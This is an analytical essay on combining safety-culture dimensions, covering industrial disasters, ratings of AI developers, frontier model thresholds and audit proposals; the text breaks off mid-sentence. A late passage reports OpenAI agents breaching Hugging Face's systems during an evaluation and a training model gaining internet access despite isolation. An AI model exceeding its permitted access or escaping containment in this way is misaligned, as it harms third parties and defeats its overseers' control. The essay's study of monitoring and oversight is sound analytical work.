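The use of total scores may partly explain why safety culture surveys predict accidents poorly. If strong dimensions can't make up for a failing one, a total that lets high scores offset low ones will be a poor predictor even when the dimension scores are accurate. Cooper's evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the surveys measure safety badly.

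A Dutch case shows that scores on individual dimensions can be misleading. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022) surveyed an air force helicopter squadron a few weeks before one of its helicopters hit a light post while taxiing in 2013. In *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, they compared the survey with the separate accident investigation on seven indicators. The findings clearly agreed on staff empowerment, partly agreed on two other indicators, and disagreed on the remaining four: rule-breaking, the balance between safety and the mission, openness, and awareness of one's own limits.

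On openness, for example, most respondents had chosen descriptions from the two most mature levels, but the investigators found that poor communication within the crew had contributed to the accident. The survey did identify one relevant weakness, in learning. When asked about it, 39% of respondents said that nothing changed after a safety report, which was the most common answer, and the investigators noted similarities with an earlier accident.

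However, the paper's title claims too much. One accident can't establish that good scores predict bad outcomes. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members replied, and one crew's behaviour on one day may not be typical of the squadron.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker examined the safety culture at all five of BP's US refineries and reported in January 2007.

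The Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling process hazards (the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases). Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts. A campaign to make people hold handrails may well lower these rates without preventing process accidents such as the overfilling of a tower.

BP's managers took few injuries as a sign that process hazards were not a problem. This is slightly different from offsetting, which would have meant deciding that few injuries made up for poor control of those hazards. The practical effect was much the same, because a good result in one area hid a failing in another. As at Davis-Besse, the reassuring indicators did not cover the danger.

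Texas City is nevertheless poor evidence that one weak dimension can cause a disaster at an otherwise strong site. Investigators found problems with maintenance, training, supervision, staffing and learning from earlier incidents, so a full assessment would probably have produced a low average too. Cooper's general doubts about surveys also don't fit this case well, because two months before the explosion, consultants who had surveyed and interviewed the refinery's workforce reported that many workers feared being killed at work.

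The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. The rig had gone seven years without a lost-time injury. According to Cooper, the crew had been told a month earlier that a climate assessment showed a strong safety culture. But a confidential survey taken in the weeks before the explosion, and reported by the New York Times that July, found that many workers feared reprisals if they reported problems. The rig looks more like site B, with a good overall result but a serious weakness in reporting. The survey doesn't establish that fear of reporting caused the explosion, which also involved a failed cement job and a misread pressure test.

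### Sites with the same weakness and no accident

Accident investigators already know the outcome, so after an explosion an unanswered complaint looks like a missed warning. A similar complaint at a plant that never exploded gets little attention. Investigators also look for weaknesses, and few organisations are strong on every dimension, so it is not very surprising that they find a weak one after an accident.

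Whether the weakness matters depends on how common it is elsewhere. Suppose five plants have had serious accidents and investigators found poor reporting at four of them. Another 1,000 plants have had no accident:

| Accident-free plants with poor reporting | Accident rate with poor reporting | Accident rate with good reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 4 in 804, or 0.5% | 1 in 201, or 0.5% |
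| 100 of 1,000 | 4 in 104, or 3.8% | 1 in 901, or 0.1% |

The findings of the five investigations would be the same in both cases, although poor reporting makes no difference to accident risk in the first case and goes with a risk about 35 times higher in the second. Even in the second case, 100 of the 104 plants with poor reporting have had no accident.

Cooper notes that several major process disasters happened at facilities with very few personal injuries, but many facilities with few injuries never have a disaster. These cases show that a disaster can happen despite a low injury rate, but they don't show that a low rate makes one more likely.

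The Baker panel examined the refinery where the explosion happened and four others that had had no such explosion. It found poor operating discipline and tolerance of serious departures from safe practice at all five, so those weaknesses did not make a disaster inevitable. Five sites are too few to show whether strengths in other areas protected the other four refineries or whether they were just lucky.

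Near misses would provide more data than accidents. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, a report on offshore oil and gas, points out that waiting for an accident means missing the chance to find weaknesses beforehand. But near-miss counts depend on staff reports, so they are least reliable at sites where reporting is worst. Equipment records and outside observation would be better outcomes for testing the reporting dimension.

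Even with good outcome data, researchers would struggle to find enough uneven sites, meaning those that are strong on one dimension and weak on another. If leadership and reporting scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.6 across sites, only about one site in 220 is in the top fifth for leadership and the bottom fifth for reporting. A study of 200 sites would typically include one such site or none, far too few to test whether strong leadership makes up for weak reporting. Researchers would do better to search a large survey database for uneven sites, match each with a balanced site that has the same average score, and follow both for several years.

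## How published ratings of AI developers combine safety domains

Nuclear and aviation assessors can question employees, but outsiders who rate the developers of advanced AI systems mostly have to rely on what the companies publish. Two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, produce detailed ratings that combine several components of safety into one score. Neither surveys the developers' staff, so the scores mainly measure safety practices, and often just promises about them, rather than safety culture or climate.

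The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on company documents, research papers, tests of AI models, news reports and a questionnaire that the companies fill in. The institute acknowledges that this approach "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It must also assume that official company reports are true, and it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs.

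### From 37 indicators to one grade

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine developers. The institute's staff collected evidence on each developer for 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release. Seven outside experts then reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades in six domains, on a scale from A+ (4.3) through B (3.0) and C (2.0) to F (0). Not every expert graded every domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each expert could decide how much a missing policy or a bad incident mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the total.

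In the table, the number after each domain is its number of indicators.

| Company | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance and accountability (4) | Information sharing (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
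| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Existential safety covers a company's preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities, including the risk that people lose control of them. Anthropic got a D+ in this domain but the highest total. If it had scored zero there, its total would have fallen only to about 2.4, which is a C+ and still the highest. Another quarter of a grade point in information sharing would have raised its total to a B-, with no change in existential safety.

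Offsetting also happens within domains, through the experts' own judgment. The experts found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for existential risk. These three scored above the other six companies only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. Their D and D+ grades therefore already reflect offsetting, which a non-compensatory rule for combining domains would not undo.

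Something similar may have happened in the safety frameworks domain. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. Anthropic received the best grade in this domain, a B-, because the experts found its framework the most detailed. Yet one of them thought Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks across the industry by dropping its promise that it would pause development even if competitors did not.

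Weighting domains equally also gives indicators unequal weights, because some domains have more indicators than others. If an expert weights the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four on existential safety counts for 4.2% of the total (1/24), and each of the ten on information sharing counts for 1.7% (1/60). One of those ten is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, which five of the nine companies did.

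### The same grades under other rules

The Future of Life Institute publishes domain grades only as letters, so anyone who recalculates the totals has to convert the letters back into numbers. The results are approximate because the institute appears to round down. For example, it gives Anthropic's 2.66 a C+ (2.3), although the score is much closer to a B- (2.7). The same report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table of grades and a C+ in the text. The institute's web page for the index describes a grading scale without pluses or minuses.

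OpenAI's apparent fall from C+ in the previous edition to C results from a difference of 0.02 points. If the scores had been rounded to the nearest grade, OpenAI would have kept its C+ and Anthropic would have received a B-, which would have made eWeek's headline wrong. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although their scores differ by 0.27.

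In the next table, all columns except the published totals use the letter values. The cap again has a margin of one point.

| Company | Published total | Average of letter values | Geometric mean | Cap | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.30 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.10 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.95 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.00 | F |
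| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | F |

For all nine companies, the published total is higher than the average of the letter values, as one would expect if the institute rounds down. The clearest case is Mistral, whose one D- can contribute at most about 0.17 to the total, so some of its five Fs must stand for scores above zero.

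Existential safety is the lowest or joint-lowest domain for every company, so taking the minimum shows the industry's common weakness. But it gives six of the nine companies an F, so it can't distinguish between them. The geometric mean has the same problem because a single F reduces it to 0, although unrounded scores would probably produce small positive numbers.

The cap lowers Anthropic's score to 2.30, which is still a C+, and barely changes the other developers' scores. With a margin of half a point, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at 1.80, a C-, and Google DeepMind would get 1.50, a D+.

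None of the nine developers would pass a rule requiring at least a C in every domain. If the rule excluded existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI would pass, but Google DeepMind would fail because of its C- for governance. A rule that no developer passes is useless to a customer who has to choose one, but it could be right for a regulator deciding whether any of them is ready to build much more powerful systems, since none of them may be ready.

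The order of the leading companies hardly depends on the aggregation rule. In letter grades, no company beats Anthropic in any domain, OpenAI is at least level with Google DeepMind in all six, and Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta in all six. Any rule under which a better domain grade can't lower the total therefore keeps these four in that order, apart from ties. In the institute's unrounded scores, however, OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic in risk assessment. Even ranking companies by their lowest grade, with ties broken by the next-lowest, reproduces the published order except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose published totals differ by only 0.01, swap places.

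The choice of aggregation rule affects the leading companies' grades much more than it affects which companies lead. A C+ suggests a company that does most things passably, whereas a D+ suggests one that is badly prepared for the most serious risk in its field. The experts' comments support the second description, calling the leaders' constructive attempts to deal with existential risk "entirely inadequate".

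As with questionnaire scores, the same grade may not be equally bad in every domain. Nobody has shown how to control a system more capable than people, whereas publishing information is easier. If the experts graded both domains against what safety requires, low grades for control are informative even though the task is hard. If they were harsher in one domain than in another, the minimum would partly measure their harshness. The institute gave them grading scales based on absolute standards, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how closely the experts agreed.

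### The indicator on reporting culture

The index's closest measure of safety culture is an indicator called "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", which covers whether employees feel they can safely report concerns about AI safety. The evidence comes from leaders' behaviour, third-party accounts and past incidents, not from a survey of employees.

Reporting culture is one of four indicators in the governance domain. The other three cover the company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy it publishes, and the quality of that policy. If experts weight the four equally, a fall from A to F on reporting culture lowers the total by 4 ÷ 24, or 0.17. If Anthropic fell from B to F on this indicator alone, its total would drop from 2.66 to about 2.54, which is still a C+. Even a zero for the whole governance domain would leave Anthropic with a C, ahead of Google DeepMind.

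An expert who regards reporting as critical can give a company an F for governance on that basis alone. But the institute averages that F with the other experts' grades, so it becomes a small deduction rather than a veto. Suppose five experts grade a company that has good written policies but a history of punishing people who speak up. Four weight the indicators equally and give a C, and the fifth gives an F. The domain score is (4 × 2.0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 1.6, or a D+, and the company's total is only 0.07 lower than if all five had given a C.

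The grades suggest that a company's policies can partly offset its record. The experts found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. The mismatch was greatest at Meta, which had enforced an agreement that barred criticism of the company. Meta still got a D+ for governance, while Z.ai, with no policy and no reported retaliation, got an F. This may be fair, since a company with no channel for complaints deserves little credit for a lack of complaints. But employees may not be able to tell from the two grades which company is safer to complain about.

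Missing evidence is hard to rate. Some experts thought there was little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. A lack of reported retaliation could mean that staff have nothing to fear or that they are too frightened to talk. The institute's questionnaire doesn't help much to distinguish the two, because managers answer its 16 questions on whistleblowing policies. A short anonymous staff survey would be better evidence, although fear could distort those answers too.

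### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI rates a narrower subject in more detail. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* introduces an early version of SaferAI's ratings, which scored companies out of 5 and counted anything above 4 as strong risk management. Every company scored far below 4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) uses percentages instead and assesses only the text of each company's safety framework. It covers the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

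The rating has 65 criteria, which draw on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% on one it partly addresses, 50% on one it covers decently but with important gaps, and 100% on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Weighted averages combine the criteria into four dimensions, which count equally toward the total score. Total scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and the median is 18%.

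The table shows six of the twelve companies. The last two columns recalculate the result from the four dimension scores.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 21% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 28% | 33% |
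| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 23% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 5% | 14% |

Here the aggregation rule affects which developer leads. Anthropic leads on the average because of its high governance score. OpenAI leads on the minimum and, narrowly, on the geometric mean, because its four scores are more even. OpenAI would also lead on the average if the weight on governance fell from 25% to less than about 19% and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. A geometric mean is easier to defend for these scores than for questionnaire answers, because a score of 0% naturally means that the framework does not address the matter.

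(The third-placed company, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, had help from SaferAI in writing its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.)

### What a criterion is worth

Most of the 65 criteria have very little weight because they are spread over several levels. The criterion on speak-up culture makes up a third of the culture score, which is 10% of the governance score, which is 25% of the total. Its weight is therefore about 0.8% of the total, a fifth of the reporting-culture indicator's weight in the Future of Life Institute's index with equal weights. Anthropic scored 90% on this criterion, partly for promising anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. If Anthropic deleted all its speak-up commitments from its framework, its total would fall by about 0.75 of a percentage point.

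Meta and Google DeepMind are among six companies that scored 0% on speak-up culture. Meta could gain the same 0.75 points by matching Anthropic's promises. It would gain 1.25 points by raising its coverage of the risks in the research literature from 25% to 50%, which requires no change in how it treats its staff. A company interested mainly in its score would therefore work on risk coverage first.

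A promise not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators has even less weight, under 0.2% of the total, and all twelve companies scored 0% on it. If outside evaluation is supposed to check everything else a company claims, it is strange that better documentation elsewhere can make up for the lack of this promise.

A larger example is the commitment to halt development when safeguards are inadequate, which carries 3.25% of the total. The paper gives Anthropic 50% on this criterion, based on its May 2025 framework. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that framework and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. If its score on the criterion fell to zero and nothing else changed, its total would drop by 1.6 points, just enough to put it behind OpenAI. Other changes in the new framework could raise or lower its total. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future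 of Life Institute, so the paper's scores are no longer current.

SaferAI scores a company's security measures by taking the higher of two results instead of an average. One result is for defining the measures and proving that they are sufficient, and the other is for having outsiders verify them. This is more lenient than an average, but it makes sense because both routes lead to the same goal, and a company that has one may not need the other. That argument is harder to make for governance and risk identification, which SaferAI does average. The outside verification route has not raised any company's score so far, because no company did better on it than on its own measures.

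### The peer ceiling

To estimate how high a company could realistically score, Stelling and colleagues take the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combine these scores using the usual weights. The result, which they call the peer ceiling, is 54%, three times the median score.

The ceiling is the score a company's framework would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every point. No company has such a framework, and the ceiling is not a pass mark. It may be somewhat optimistic, because 16 of the 65 top scores come from companies outside the five leading developers. These companies may find it easy to promise a lot if nobody expects their models to become dangerous soon. Practices that work at one company may also not work at another.

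The ceiling is most useful for telling whether companies score low because they haven't adopted good existing practices or because few such practices exist. For governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median company scores 20%, so good commitments on audits, committees and risk officers exist but most companies haven't adopted them. For risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%, so even the best frameworks offer little for other companies to copy. For the search for previously unknown risks, it is 10%.

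SaferAI's scale is absolute, unlike that of the British nuclear inventory's investigation scores, so if every company is weak in the same area, even the highest score in that area is low. A single company's total still hides the weakness.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the Future of Life Institute's index but slightly behind it in SaferAI's ratings. A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch by Zach Stein-Perlman, also ranks Google DeepMind ahead of Meta.

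| Measure | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, total | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks | C | C- |
| AI Lab Watch, total | 20% | 5% |
| SaferAI, total | 20% | 21% |
| SaferAI, risk modelling | 13% | 41% |
| SaferAI, monitoring for novel risks | 10% | 63% |
| SaferAI, security measures | 25% | 10% |

According to Stelling and colleagues, the ratings differ because they cover different things. SaferAI considers only explicit commitments in each developer's framework. Meta describes how it identifies ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and commits to looking for new risks after release. Google DeepMind more often says it "may" do something. The other ratings also count things like safety research and published test results, on which Google DeepMind does better.

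When letter grades are converted to numbers, Google DeepMind leads Meta by a total of 5.4 grade points across the Future of Life Institute's six domains, and only 0.3 of those points come from safety frameworks. The largest differences are in information sharing and current harms, which SaferAI doesn't rate.

But scope can't be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind is also ahead in the safety frameworks domain. SaferAI supplied the indicators and evidence for that domain, but the institute's own experts did the grading. They also had evidence up to June 2026, by which time companies had updated their frameworks. Either the experts gave less weight than SaferAI to Meta's detailed threat scenarios, or the later documents changed the result.

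Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings is also very small, at roughly one percentage point. Meta scored 50% for publishing models of how its risks could lead to harm, and a drop of one step, to 25%, would lower its total by about as much as that lead. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about such steps, though they had several researchers check the scores. The two companies are probably best treated as level on SaferAI's measure, though their profiles show that Google DeepMind is stronger on treatment and Meta is stronger on analysis.

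### The case for a single score

The raters have good reasons to publish numbers. Stelling and colleagues argue that comparisons show which commitments are feasible, since a company cannot easily claim a practice is impossible when a competitor has adopted it. Public scores may also put pressure on companies that care about recruitment and relations with regulators. A fixed method lets outsiders see whether a framework is improving. The institute also wants to make scattered claims comparable for specialists and the general public.

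A profile would serve most of these purposes as well as a total does. An F for existential safety can embarrass a company, and a competitor's good practice is visible only in single criteria. The total mainly adds a ranking that people can read at a glance. Neither rater explains, in its account of its methods, why a strong domain should make up for a failing one. SaferAI says only that it weighted the criteria by their importance for risk management.

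The two raters also made opposite choices about discretion. The institute's experts can treat a scandal as decisive, which a fixed formula can't do, but the institute notes that this freedom is in tension with consistency. It also makes the institute's trends hard to read, since one expert and two indicators were new in the Summer 2026 edition. With SaferAI's fixed criteria and published reasoning, anyone can recalculate the result, and a company can see exactly which sentences to add to its framework.

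That could become a problem if companies start working for the score, as some organisations did under the Safety Culture Ladder's old points system. A safety framework is easier to improve than a construction site, because a company only has to edit the document. Stelling and colleagues recognise that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. As an example of a promise without follow-through, they cite xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report.

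## Setting minimum requirements for safety culture at AI developers

Most developers of advanced AI already apply non-compensatory rules to their models, but not to themselves. Their safety frameworks set a separate threshold for each kind of dangerous capability, and a model that reaches any one threshold needs extra safeguards regardless of its other results. The requirements for the developers as organisations are much vaguer.

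### Thresholds for models

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model's risk from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy. It would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. The sample scorecard has no overall rating, but OpenAI's commitments took effect when any one category got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states that a model's overall rating is its highest rating in any category. GPT-4o was rated medium overall because it was borderline medium for persuasion, although it was low in the other three categories.

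Judging a model by its highest risk rating works like taking the minimum of a set of safety scores, because a higher rating means more risk. If OpenAI had instead numbered the levels from 1 to 4 and averaged them, a model rated critical in cybersecurity and low in the other three categories would have scored 1.75. That is below medium, which is 2, so OpenAI could have released it.

Like the minimum, this rule does not account for accumulation. A model with four medium ratings would have had the same overall rating as GPT-4o, even though OpenAI acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact.

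OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in any of them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for cybersecurity, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The cybersecurity rating alone meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, even if its biology result had been harmless.

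Within a category, however, safeguards are supposed to make up for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards made it safe enough to release. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it judges its layers of protection in combination, and relies more on isolation and monitoring when it is less sure that a model behaves as intended. This is reasonable if the layers tend to fail for different reasons.

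Developers can also rewrite their thresholds. In 2023, a model could reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". By 2026, doing so in many well-protected critical systems was enough. That change made the level easier to reach, but a developer could just as easily make a level harder to reach.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting a release, and eight have them for halting development. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define levels separately for each systemic risk.

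*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework for prioritising only 3 of the 24 risk categories on an MIT list, and for requesting evaluations but not requiring them. A strict rule does not protect against a danger that nobody has rated, as was the case at Davis-Besse.

None of these rules measures safety culture. A developer whose employees are afraid to report problems could still release a model with low ratings throughout. The ratings also depend on those employees, who design the tests, run them and interpret the results. If an engineer thinks a test was too easy but says nothing, the model gets a low rating and the developer adds no safeguards.

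### What laws and audits require of developers

The European code comes closest to a requirement about safety culture. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code gives seven example indicators of such a culture, including the freedom to challenge decisions, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reports that lead to action, and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities.

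These would make a decent list of dimensions, but the code doesn't set a minimum for any of them or specify how to combine them. A signatory with bad survey results could point to its well-publicised whistleblowing policy instead.

Illinois has gone further on enforcement. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier AI developers. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor must assess whether the developer has "substantially complied". This phrase implies that some failings are tolerable, but not which ones or how many. Auditors could therefore disagree about whether an ignored safety report is decisive or a small exception in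 a good record.

The law also has useful provisions on reporting. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must run an anonymous internal channel, update employees every month on the reports they made, and send officers and directors a summary every quarter. It is less clear whether the auditor will check any of this. Skadden says the audit covers compliance with the Act's obligations in general, whereas DLA Piper (2026) says it covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks. On the narrower reading, a developer could neglect its reporting channel and still get a good audit.

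Auditors will have access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But they will test developers against the developers' own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a developer that commits to less will have fewer requirements to meet.

In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish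 a common auditor or testing method.

The accord makes the board committee responsible for ensuring that "any issues identified are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Taken literally, this is a non-compensatory rule, because a company would have to fix every identified issue however well it did elsewhere. But the companies and the auditors they choose will decide what counts as an issue. None of the four promises mentions whether employees can raise concerns.

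Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a broader audit of the whole organisation. Auditors would see governance records, interview staff and periodically reassess safety culture, with extra reviews after serious incidents. Four assurance levels would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as the near-term goal for leading developers and consider the top two not yet feasible.

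These assurance levels rate the audit, not the company, so an auditor could find with high confidence that a company's safety culture is terrible. None of the proposal's eight design principles is a rule for combining findings, so an auditor would still have to decide whether good information security makes up for frightened staff.

### Three candidates for critical dimensions

If developers had to meet minimum requirements for safety culture, someone would need to decide which dimensions are critical. A dimension is a good candidate if its failure makes the rest of the assessment less trustworthy, or if strength in other dimensions can't compensate for it. Freedom to raise concerns, authority to stop a training run or release, and action on reported incidents seem to qualify.

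OpenAI's accounts of two incidents in 2026 allow a rough check. In July, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, a model in training gained limited internet access despite OpenAI's isolation measures.

The best evidence concerns authority to stop. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert from its monitoring system is a false alarm. This is a good default because uncertainty leads to a pause rather than to more training.

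OpenAI has also stopped work several times. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that uses rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and later held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. These pauses were expensive, so they are decent evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes stop work.

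They are weaker evidence about anyone else's authority. Under the 2023 framework, the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, the board could reverse it, and the internal safety advisory group could not block it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* still limits the group to making recommendations to the leadership. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, but how far this works as a veto depends on whether leaders can overrule the reviewers. A real test would be a case in which a researcher wanted to stop a run on ambiguous evidence and the leadership wanted to continue.

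The evidence on how well OpenAI acts on incidents is mixed. OpenAI admits that before July its monitoring did not cover every training and inference run that used tools, and it later expanded the monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the July activity with the new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point where the agents breached Hugging Face. In September, the system flagged a problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

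OpenAI had strengthened its network isolation after July, but a model still reached the internet in September. An assessor could give OpenAI a high score for responding faster or a low one because a similar failure recurred. The assessor should score response speed and recurrence separately, since an average would hide the repeated failure.

In principle, freedom to raise concerns has the strongest case for a minimum requirement, because assessors rely on employees for much of their evidence about everything else. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September hardly help to assess it, though, because they describe automated monitoring and alerts in detail but don't mention any employee raising a concern. An engineer might well have noticed the gaps in monitoring before July, but outsiders can't tell whether managers ignored a report, people were afraid to speak, or everyone thought the coverage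 was adequate.

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own descriptions of itself, and the company has obvious reasons to emphasise how quickly it responded. It would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI is worse than a developer that discloses less.

### The missing employee survey

No AI developer appears to have published an anonymous safety climate survey of its staff, though a useful one could be short. An outside organisation could ask employees whether they had held back a safety concern in the past year, whether anyone had acted on their last report, and whether they could pause a run without harming their careers. The organisation would have to publish the response rate and withhold results for teams so small that managers could guess who said what.

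Even a good survey would miss people who had already left. Suppose 200 of a developer's 1,000 employees rate their freedom to raise concerns at 2.0 and the other 800 rate it at 4.0. The average is 3.6. If half of the unhappy group resigns, the average rises to about 3.8, even though nobody has changed their mind and the company has lost 100 of the people most likely to see a problem. Surveying recent leavers would help, as long as no agreement with their former employer discourages them from answering.

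Hiring has a similar effect. If the same company loses 150 people in a year and grows to 1,800, only 850 of its employees, or 47%, were there for the previous survey. A change in the score may then reflect who works there rather than how the company treats them.

### What carries over from nuclear power and aviation

Several practices from other industries transfer easily to AI developers. An auditor can name the critical dimensions before seeing any results. The auditor can also treat one credible case of managers intimidating a team as enough to investigate, as US nuclear regulators do. Defining each level of safety culture with a written description, as in European air navigation, is also practical. An auditor can check a description such as "Managers consult employees with different views" without knowing how other companies score.

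Resident inspectors are the main part of US nuclear oversight that doesn't transfer to AI. They work at the plants and can notice when a reassuring survey doesn't match what happens on site. No regulator has a comparable presence at AI developers. The auditors in Illinois will have good access to documents, but the developers will hire them.

AI developers also have no validated questionnaire like the British nuclear inventory. Someone would have to rewrite questions about maintenance or operating procedures for AI researchers and then test them again.

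Even with a good questionnaire, there may be too few AI developers for a useful benchmark. Suppose the threshold for concern is one standard deviation below the industry mean, as in the British inventory. If 14 organisations scored 4.0 and one scored 2.5, the threshold would be about 3.5. If only five scored 4.0 and one scored 2.5, it would be about 3.2, so a single low-scoring developer would noticeably lower the standard for the others. A fixed standard is therefore much safer than a relative one for AI developers.

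### An illustrative rule

Suppose an independent body scores three developers from 1 to 5 and publishes their profiles. Freedom to raise concerns and authority to stop are the critical dimensions. Acting on incidents is not on the critical list for now, because slow action leaves records, such as overdue repairs, that an auditor can find later, while silence and a lack of authority leave much less evidence.

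The rule has two parts:

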